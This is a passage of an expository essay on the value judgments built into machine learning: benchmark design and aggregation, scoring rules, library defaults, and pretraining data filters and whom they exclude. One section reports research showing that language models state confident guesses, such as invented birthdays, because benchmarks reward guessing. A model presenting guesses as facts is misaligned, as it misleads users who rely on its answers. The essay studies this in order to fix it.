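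In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The division could therefore help a developer who cares most about problems that current models can't solve, though Liu and colleagues call its effect a bias. Bay and Yearick say the right choice depends on the goal of training. The developer of a medical assistant might also want the extra weight on questions that a model already gets right 95% of the time, if the remaining 5% of answers could hurt someone.

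## Benchmarks: which tasks count and how answers are scored

Unlike a loss function, which shapes one model, a benchmark can shape a whole field, because researchers use its scores to decide which methods to publish and build on. Its designers have to choose the tasks, how to combine the results into a ranking, and how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

Benchmarks became standard practice because the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of the early work on AI, wanted to know what it was getting for its money. Researchers had promised it a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA responded to years of disappointment by adopting shared tasks in the late 1980s. Participants built their systems with the same data,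 and DARPA judged the results on data they had not seen.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

When most researchers in a field test on the same few datasets, the people who made those datasets have a lot of influence over what everyone else tries to improve. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this concentration with data from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers to which anyone could contribute. For each of 133 tasks, such as recognizing faces, they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality. If a task has *n* datasets and papers use dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, then

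*G* = (the sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n* × the total number of uses)

They then multiplied *G* by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. A result of 0 means that papers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360, so *G* = 360/(2 × 4 × 100) = 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60.

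Adjusted for each task's size and age, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 from 2015 to 2020, though by less in language processing. The leading datasets may have become more dominant, but the coefficient also rises when researchers publish many new datasets that few others use. Koch and colleagues did find that, for most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks but used the new ones less.

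Researchers often borrow datasets made for a different task. In more than half of computer vision tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on datasets made for that purpose. A borrowed dataset can work well, but its contents reflect what someone else was trying to measure.

Koch and colleagues also traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institutions that introduced them, going by the last author's employer. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those uses. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most popular datasets, and those four made up about a third of all use. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the funders' interests shaped the field's agenda, though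 such funders have obvious reasons to want better face recognition.

Later counts show similar concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the other 95%. Part of this gap exists because older datasets have had more time to gain users. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision matched the rest.

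*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found the same habit in research on education data. Of the 172 datasets in its sample of papers, 67.4% came from earlier publications, and researchers used a few of them very often. Rewarding people for making new datasets may do little to change this. Two datasets that won a prize in the field appeared in six papers each, but another winner appeared in only one.

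### What agent benchmarks test and what people do at work

AI agents carry out tasks step by step in a browser or another software environment, and their developers often say they want to help people with their jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They sampled tasks from each benchmark and had a language model match each sampled task to skills and kinds of work. Human annotators checked 90 examples and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

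The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the team estimates that people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks on computers. Agent benchmarks focus on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and mostly neglect dealing with other people. The matching is too rough to distinguish 0.3% from 0.7%, but a one-in-ten error rate could hardly explain such a strong emphasis on computing.

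Adding more tasks does not necessarily make a benchmark broader:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kinds of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

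The database groups occupations into 23 families, so GDPval's 47.8% means 11 families. A family counts as covered if it has even one matching task, so these figures are generous estimates of coverage.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while experienced managers may disagree about whether a reorganisation was a good idea. They also acknowledge a reasonable argument for concentrating on software, which is that people can use better software in almost any other kind of work.

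A balanced set of tasks is harder to define. Wang and colleagues compare the benchmarks with both the number of people in each kind of work and the total wages they earn. Suppose ten lawyers earn $200,000 each and 50 care workers earn $40,000 each. Care work should have five times as many tasks as law if tasks are allocated by employment, but the same number if they are allocated by total wages. A developer who wants to sell agents might prefer to use wages. Someone who wants to relieve people of dull or dangerous work would use neither measure, and some workers would probably prefer that developers not target their jobs at all.

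A benchmark can also cover an occupation without covering most of what people in it do. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both scores and coverage of work activities for its own benchmark. For economists, AI scored 0.88, but the questions covered only two of the ten relevant work activities. In another occupation, AI scored 0.93 on questions covering one of 11 activities. A headline that AI can do 88% of an economist's job would therefore be wrong, even if every answer was graded correctly.

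### What people conclude from a score

Designers of intelligence tests have had to choose which tasks to include for over a century. *Making Intelligence* describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes a person and praises them. No choice of tasks for an intelligence test is neutral, because it depends partly on which abilities people admire or need. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to select children for longer and more academic courses, and doctors use cognitive tests to detect dementia. A task that is useful for one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another.

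Some psychologists hope to avoid the problem with statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so researchers can calculate a common factor, called *g*, that accounts for nearly half of the variation in scores. However, *Making Intelligence* argues that *g* does not determine which narrower abilities matter, and that researchers have long worried that *g* may change depending on which tasks are used. A similar statistic for language models would have the same weakness. If most tasks involve programming, the common factor will largely reflect skill at programming.

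*Making Intelligence* also points out that researchers have to decide what makes a test valid. They can check whether its scores predict later outcomes, but they must first decide which outcomes matter. A test that predicts school grades may not predict whether someone will be a good nurse.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the theory of validity from psychology to machine learning benchmarks. On their account, validity belongs to a conclusion that someone draws from a score, and the same score can support one conclusion and not another. They write this as

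*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the extra assumptions and *I* the conclusion. The most modest conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new data of the same kind. This is safe if the test data had no influence on the model, if each example is an independent draw from the same source as the new data, and if there are enough examples.

More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. A researcher who treats a good score on ImageNet as progress on image classification in general must assume that the improvement carries over to other collections of images, and that ImageNet's categories represent the general problem reasonably well. Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did badly. Life may be that unpredictable, but the sample may also have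 been too small, or the data may have left out something important.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence on both sides, and then narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence. Suppose the delivery firm wants to conclude from a benchmark score that its camera is safe to use in a new city. It must assume that the benchmark's pedestrians resemble that city's pedestrians, and that the errors the benchmark counts are the ones that lead to injuries. If the photographs were all taken on dry summer days, the firm could limit its conclusion to those conditions or collect photographs in the rain.

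### Mean scores and mean ranks

Designers of a benchmark with several tasks usually combine the results to produce a single ranking. Suppose the firm tests two cameras on yes-or-no questions about whether there is a pedestrian in a photograph:

| Task | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 95% | 70% |
| At night | 60% | 65% |
| In rain | 60% | 65% |
| Mean score | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 1.33 |

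Camera A has the better mean score, but camera B has the better mean rank. The mean score gives a percentage point the same value on every task, so A's 25-point lead by day outweighs B's two 5-point leads. The mean rank depends only on the order of the cameras on each task, and B comes first on two tasks out of three.

Neither calculation accounts for when the firm delivers its parcels. If a share *w* of its trips are by day, and the rest are at night or in rain, A makes fewer errors overall when 25*w* > 5(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 1/6. A firm that works mostly by day should prefer A, unless mistakes at night are much more dangerous. The plain average gives each task a third of the weight, which is a judgment about importance even if the designers meant to avoid making one.

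*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark "cardinal" if it combines scores across tasks and "ordinal" if it combines rankings. Both kinds are widely used. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, averages accuracy, while HELM, another large collection, ranks models by how often they beat other models. Developers also combine different qualities into one score. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a 2022 Anthropic chart that shows helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as one accuracy score. A reader of that chart cannot tell whether a better score came from more honesty or more helpfulness.

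### Why rankings change when nothing important has changed

A problem with averaging scores is that tasks with widely varying scores have more influence than tasks with similar scores. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to 80% of the daytime questions with random ones. Both cameras will get about half of those questions right, so A's daytime score falls to 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59% and B's falls to 54%. A is still better by day and B at night and in rain, but B now wins because its mean is 61.3% and A's is 59.7%.

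Ranking the models on each task avoids this problem and creates another. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks:

- On four tasks, the order is A, B, C.
- On three tasks, it is B, C, A.
- On two tasks, it is C, A, B.

A model earns one win each time it beats another model on a task. Across nine tasks, A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Then a fourth model, D, joins. It ranks between B and C on the first seven tasks, coming third on the first four and second on the next three, and it comes last on the final two. B beats D on all nine tasks, but A beats D on only six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though neither model has changed and their order on each task is the same. The paper prints 17 for A, which does not affect the result.

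The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no voting system can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task determines the result regardless of the others.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
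- The order of two models depends only on their order on each task, and not on which other models take part.
- The rule works for any set of rankings that the tasks could produce.

HELM's method fails the third condition. Zhang and Hardt measured how often rankings change in practice, because the theorem does not show this and does not apply directly to averages of scores. They calculated how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree, which they call diversity, and searched for the irrelevant changes that would disturb its ranking the most. These changes were random labels for benchmarks that average scores and additional weaker models for benchmarks that combine rankings.

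Across seven cardinal benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity to irrelevant changes had a correlation of 0.96, with sensitivity measured as the share of model pairs that swapped places. Across 11 ordinal benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61. SuperGLUE's tasks mostly rank models similarly, and irrelevant changes could reverse at most about 12% of model pairs. In OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combines science questions, mathematics and common sense, they could reverse 54%.

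These are worst cases, because to reach 54% the search could replace about 99% of a task's labels with random ones, which no designer would do by accident. A milder test that kept at least half of the labels in every task still reversed 13% of the pairs in OpenLLM and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places. The effect on ordinal benchmarks is also smaller than some of the figures suggest. In over half of these benchmarks, adding weaker models moved one of the top models at least halfway through the ranking of the leaders, but several of those rankings contained only about five models, so halfway means two places.

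The results are good evidence that small differences in overall rank mean little on a diverse benchmark. A designer could get a steadier ranking by choosing tasks that rank models similarly, but the benchmark would then test fewer abilities. Publishing the score for every task is a better solution for most readers, because those with particular needs, such as a firm that delivers at night, can apply their own weights. Separate scores don't help someone who must pick a single overall winner, such as a competition organiser.

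### What a wrong answer costs

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to make things up. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* when it answers and 0 when it replies "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right.

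The paper begins with an example in which Adam Kalai, one of its authors, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to give his birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Such errors come partly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the resulting model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but that would lower its results under this scoring.

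Their remedy is to take away points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence target *t*, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is then worthwhile when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target. The threshold for reporting pneumonia follows from the same reasoning.

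Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and, on average, gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Confidence target *t* | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Bluffing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 36 |
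| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −220 |

The first row is ordinary grading, and the bluffing model wins. The two would tie at a target of 0.2, which is the bluffing model's chance of guessing correctly. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.)

People have graded exams like this for a long time. The entrance exam for India's engineering colleges deducts points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate test for made-up answers would have little effect, they argue, if a model that did well on it lost points on all the others. They checked how ten popular benchmarks treat a model that declines to answer:

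| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the model followed instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | A language model checks the answer against the correct one | None |
| WildBench | A language model grades the answer from 1 to 10 | Partial |
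| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | A language model checks the answer against the correct one | None |
| MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | The repaired program passes its tests | None |
| HLE | Multiple choice, or a language model checks the answer | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, the tenth, may give some, but they think its instructions could still lead a grader to prefer a fairly good answer with invented details. The omission matters more for SWE-bench than for IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as a word limit, so "I don't know" would be a strange reply. On SWE-bench it would often be useful, because a programmer told that an agent could not fix a fault does not have to spend an hour discovering that the repair is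 wrong.

The table is solid evidence of how these benchmarks worked in 2025, but weaker evidence that their scoring causes models to present guesses as facts. That also depends on how much developers care about these scores when they train and choose their models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how much the scores mattered there. But public benchmarks do not force a company to reward guessing, because it can set its own training goals. A more direct test would train two copies of a model identically, choose the final version of one by ordinary scores and of the other by scores that penalize wrong answers, and then count the false statements each makes to users.

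The remedy also leaves open how high the target should be. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between questions, uses and groups of users. A wrong dose of medicine, for example, might do far more harm than a wrong birthday. They suggest that the targets could be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. A model that can adjust its caution to any stated target would be useful both where errors are dangerous and where they matter little, although users would still have to choose the target. Developers could test this ability by asking the same questions with several targets and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong.

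Scoring each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" is a simplification. A date that is one day off gets the same penalty as one that is a century off. A partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn", which is true of Kalai's birthday, gets no extra credit. Longer answers are even harder to score. A 50-sentence biography would count as an error whether it had one false sentence or 40, unless the designers decide how much each false sentence matters.

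### Why researchers share benchmarks anyway

Without a shared test, each team can choose the data and measure that suit its own method, and nobody else can easily tell whether the method is better. A common dataset and scoring rule make the claims comparable. Using test data the teams have not seen makes results hard to fake, as long as nobody trains on the answers. DARPA wanted these advantages, and they explain why researchers accept tests they know to be imperfect.

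Shared benchmarks can also help researchers with little money. Labelling a large dataset is expensive, and Koch and colleagues point out that a wealthy institution can pay for it and let everyone else use the result. Some concentration is also useful because a field has to study a benchmark closely to learn whether it works, and because only a few organisations have access to some data, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. But those organisations then decide what the data contains. Koch and colleagues suggest giving people at poorer institutions substantial funding to build their own datasets, since encouraging more datasets may not change who makes the popular ones.

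The strongest example of a successful benchmark is probably the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, a contest that has run since 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for models that did far better on it than any earlier method. Biologists already considered predicting a protein's shape an important goal, and they could compare each prediction with a correct answer. Neither is true of "general intelligence" or "good management", so a benchmark for either one partly defines the goal it is supposed to measure.

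Every fixed test leaves something out, so an omission alone is not a good reason to abandon one. It matters more whether the omitted part would change a decision people base on the score. A camera benchmark with no photographs of snow is adequate for a firm in Singapore, but one with no photographs of wheelchair users is inadequate for any city. The firm would have to collect new photographs to fix that, because changing the weights on the existing tasks cannot supply the missing cases.

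## Copied settings: data filters, library defaults and research habits

Engineers often use a setting because someone before them used it. A programmer chooses a number that works for one project and puts it in a library. Other researchers keep it so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, and a reviewer who sees a different number may ask whether it explains the improvement. Testing alternatives takes computing time, so people can keep using a number after the reason for it is gone. GRPO's division by answer length may have spread this way, from an earlier stage of training where it did no harm. Many copied settings have little effect, but some determine whose writing a language model learns from.

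### Defaults in a software library

Mantovani (2020), in *Rethinking Default Values*, observes that people commonly accept their software's defaults, although these can differ between programs for the same method. One such method is the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Its setting *C* determines how heavily training penalizes examples on the wrong side. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, *C* defaults to 1.

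*Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) calculated good defaults from many datasets. The best value of the hyperparameter *C* depended heavily on whether the researchers judged classifiers by accuracy or by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Accuracy suits a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, while AUC suits one that ranks people on a waiting list, so choosing the best default for *C* requires deciding what the classifier is for.

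Defaults can also change without the user noticing. Many support vector machines measure how similar two examples are with the formula

similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance)

This γ, which is unrelated to discounting, used to default to 1/*p* in scikit-learn, where *p* is the number of features. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the default as 1/(*p* × the variance of the data). With ten features and a variance of 100, this change lowers γ from 0.1 to 0.001, and the similarity of two examples with a squared distance of 100 rises from about 0.00005 to about 0.90. The new default is sensible because the old one made results depend on whether the data were in metres or centimetres. But a program that doesn't set γ could give different results after a scikit-learn update.

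Researchers sometimes compare methods by leaving them all at their default settings. This can decide which method wins, because some need more adjustment than others, even though treating them all alike looks fair. *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (2017) argues against the practice with a story about a fictional scientist, Dr Bunsen Honeydew of Muppet Labs, who sets the parameters of several established classifiers to 1 for every dataset.

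### How deep learning changed the test

Researchers copy not only settings but also ideas about what makes a good model. Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of deep learning reinforced itself. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, but by 2014 nearly all the entries used one. Companies built specialized chips and software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow that made these models easier to train, which gave more researchers a reason to use deep learning and to look for problems that suited it.

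The computing power used for prominent results doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months afterwards. Researchers also came to prefer tests with plentiful data and computing power, which suited deep learning. Someone who worked on another kind of model could reasonably have objected to such tests by pointing out that other methods often did better at causal or logical reasoning.

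Dotan and Milli argue convincingly that one competition could not justify the shift to deep learning. They quote a 2019 paper observing that nobody had systematically tested whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better on other vision tasks. Deep learning's later successes in translation, protein structure prediction and many other tasks are far better evidence for the shift. But they don't show whether the gains were worth the extra energy use and the mass collection of personal data, because accuracy scores don't account for either.

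### How a text filter works

The text that developers use to train language models comes largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is spam, computer code or privacy notices that appear on thousands of sites, so developers need some way to remove the worst pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe a popular method that the developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used in some form:

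1. The developers choose reference texts that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books.
2. They train a classifier to tell the reference texts from ordinary web pages.
3. They score every page by how likely the classifier considers it to be a reference text, and keep a top fraction, such as 10%.

If a type of page *x* makes up a share *p*(ref) of the reference texts and *p*(web) of the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives it the score

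*s*(*x*) = *p*(ref) / (*p*(ref) + *p*(web))

Suppose recipes make up 5% of both the reference texts and the web, while astronomy articles make up 1% of the reference texts and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.5 and astronomy articles score 0.91. A strict cut-off would remove the recipes, even though they are five times as common as astronomy articles in the texts that the developers chose as good examples.

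Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected by several such filters and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Stricter filtering usually improved the test scores, but it often made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves. The best scores came from using ARC-Easy as the reference text. They conclude that people should see this kind of filtering only as a way to fit models to benchmarks. If they are right, calling a page "high quality" mostly means that training on pages like it raises scores on the tests developers happen to use, and gaps in those tests can affect the training data too.

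Developers still have good reason to filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best-known recent filters let developers reach the same performance with as little as a tenth of the text.

### Whose writing scored well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. Their reference texts were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their classifier distinguished these texts from Common Crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy.

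They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers let them compare one kind of writing across the country and link each paper to local census data. For 968 of the schools, they used regression to estimate how much each local factor affected the average score while holding the others constant. Scores run from 0 to 100 if we express them as percentages. These are the differences that the regression predicts between two schools:

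| Difference between the schools | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | 6.9 points |
| 60% of local adults have a degree instead of 20% | 2.4 points |
| Local homes cost four times as much | 2.0 points |
| Four times as many students | 1.2 points |

A school with all four advantages would score about 12.5 points higher. Each effect is fairly small, and the factors in the regression together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

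Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored about 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so part of the gap may come from what students in different places write about, but the filter would still remove more of the articles from poorer and more rural areas.

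The scores also had little relation to other ideas of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Scores for essays from an English exam varied far more with the question than with the examiners' marks, and essays about advertising scored especially high. Among Pulitzer-winning works, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction.

The study used a reconstruction of the filter, and its sample included only schools with the same website template. GPT-3's developers also selected pages partly at random, so a low score made a page less likely to be included but didn't rule it out. Even so, the study is good evidence that a filter can favour the writing of wealthier, urban and better-educated communities without anybody intending it, because its developers chose reference texts that came mostly from such communities.

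### The filters people use now

Many developers now use FineWeb-Edu, which filters web pages by educational value. It uses a small classifier trained to reproduce ratings from 0 to 5 that a language model, Llama 3, gave to web pages. Another common filter, from the DCLM project, compares pages with texts that answer questions or follow instructions, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

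Other projects have copied FineWeb-Edu. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports translating FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions into Portuguese and giving them to GPT-4o. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, applies the FineWeb-Edu classifier to DCLM's web pages, keeping those that score above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, uses the educational filter's output without the project's usual check for toxic text, on the grounds that those pages were already filtered. Skipping the check may usually work, but an educational page can still be insulting.

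The cut-off matters as well as the ratings. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that over 80% of the Romanian pages were at primary or middle school level. A cut-off of 3.5 for educational value removed most of the preschool and primary school texts. This might suit a model meant to answer university exam questions, but it would be a poor choice for a reading tutor for six-year-olds.

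Several newer studies examine which groups these filters affect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. The study identified it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb, or about one-thirtieth as often. Of the 16 filters the study tested, 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the English more typical of White Americans.

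The percentages are rough because the software that identified the dialect made many mistakes. Native speakers who checked documents from another collection found features of African American Language in fewer than half of those the software had labelled as African American Language. Two filters that used Wikipedia as a reference were not more likely to remove the African American texts, so formal reference texts don't always have the effect one would expect from the school newspapers.

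Keeping more of this text would not necessarily help the people who speak the dialect. The native speakers thought about half of the genuine examples they checked were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Deas and colleagues therefore recommend involving speakers in choosing the sources, as well as changing the filters.

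*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied the harmful-content filters that developers use alongside quality filters. One filter was a list of sexual words previously used to clean C4, a collection of web text. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. These rates are high partly because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the result depends on which words a list contains.

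Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure is not the filters' overall error rate, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Both annotators were linguistics students, and people from the groups concerned might judge differently. The disagreement between annotators and filters is still large enough that developers should read some of what their filters remove.

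### English standards in 100 languages

Sabolčec and colleagues extended English filters to over 100 languages. They translated about five million web documents into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% of pages in each language and used them to train models with up to eight billion parameters.

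The largest models averaged 53.2% and 53.4% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.9% for a model trained on text without this kind of filter. The smallest models gained more, averaging 41.4% and 40.9% compared with 38.5%. Sabolčec and colleagues also report that their method did not add regional or cultural bias. On questions about different cultures, the large model trained with the FineWeb-Edu version scored 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for one trained with an existing multilingual filter.

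That comparison is reassuring about the translation step, but it is weak evidence that the filters are culturally neutral. Both models learned from filtered text, so the comparison can't reveal any bias the two filters share. Scores for individual countries moved in both directions. On questions about Japan, the new filter's model scored 71.7% and the older filter's model scored 79.3%, though there may be too few questions for such gaps to mean much. Sabolčec and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the original English classifier is unbiased. A test about national customs would also not show whether the filter removes informal writing or the dialects of poorer regions.

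Their experiments, which took about 33,000 GPU-hours of model training, show why developers tend to reuse filters. The team has released the finished classifiers, so other developers can filter text in many languages without repeating these experiments. This helps people who work on neglected languages, but it also spreads the original English ideas about quality much further.

### Testing every reasonable combination

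A developer who inherits a setting can find out how much it matters by changing it, but changing one setting at a time may not be enough, because the effect of one choice can depend on another. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts multiverse analysis, a method that began in psychology, to machine learning, mainly to study fairness. Researchers list the decisions behind a system and the reasonable options for each, run the analysis for every combination, and report the whole range of results. They can then look for the decisions that change the fairness scores most.

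Suppose the delivery robot's engineers must decide whether to train the camera system on photographs of partly hidden people, and whether to stop the robot at a probability of 50% or 9%. They train and test every combination, and calculate how much more often the camera misses wheelchair users than other pedestrians:

| Training photographs | Stop at 50% | Stop at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Without partly hidden people | 14 points | 5 points |
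| With partly hidden people | 8 points | 3 points |

Lowering the threshold reduces the average gap from 11 points to 4, while adding the photographs reduces it from 9.5 to 5.5. Both changes help, but the threshold matters more. A firm that tested only one combination could have reported a gap as small as 3 points or as large as 14.

*One Model Many Scores* also includes evaluation decisions in the grid. For example, the engineers could leave partly hidden people out of the test photographs. This might shrink the gap without any change to the camera or the danger to wheelchair users. A dishonest firm could look for the test that makes its system seem fairest, which the paper's subtitle calls "fairness hacking". Publishing results for every reasonable test makes this harder, though someone still has to decide which tests are reasonable.

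The main practical problem is the number of combinations. Five decisions with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten give 59,049. Testing them all is manageable for a small classifier that trains in seconds. The Romanian project needed about 600 GPU-hours for each training run and had the resources for only one run per dataset. At that rate, 243 runs would take about 146,000 GPU-hours.

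Before training a language model, developers can run several filters and cut-offs on the same sample of pages and compare what each one removes. Deas and colleagues compared 16 filters in much this way. This method can identify the few filters that are worth an expensive training run, though it cannot show how the resulting models would behave.

### Writing down what a system is for

Written records could help developers notice a copied setting before they build on it. Developers already use datasheets to describe datasets and model cards to describe trained models. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a similar document for reinforcement learning systems. According to a companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), this document would describe what the system optimizes, how designers intend it to perform and how it has performed so far. Designers would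 write the first version in advance, so that regulators and the people affected could discuss the objective while it is still easy to change.

A report on the delivery robot might state that the 5-point collision penalty is only for early training, name the person who chose it, and give a date for replacing it. A similar record for a text filter could list the reference texts and the cut-off, give the reason for each, and include a sample of the pages the filter removed. Gururangan and colleagues point out that developers rarely explain why they included particular sources, and recommend that developers document how they select text.

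It is unclear whether such records change what designers decide. Researchers probably wrote many of the NeurIPS impact statements too late to affect their projects, and a required statement can become a formality. Nait Saada and colleagues' paper on filters ends with a stock sentence about potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Researchers could test whether a Reward Report does better by asking some teams to write one before training and others afterwards, then counting how many inherited settings each group changed.

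## Whether technical reasoning can settle these choices

An engineer who has to justify a setting usually looks for a technical reason, such as a test result or a theorem. Philosophers of science have argued for over 70 years about whether such reasons can be enough. Their dispute began with how scientists decide whether to accept a claim, and most of it applies equally to a classifier that reports pneumonia.

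### How sure is sure enough

People had long argued that values affect science because scientists choose which problems to study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found this unconvincing, since a critic can reply that choosing a problem happens before the science starts. He offered a stronger argument:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
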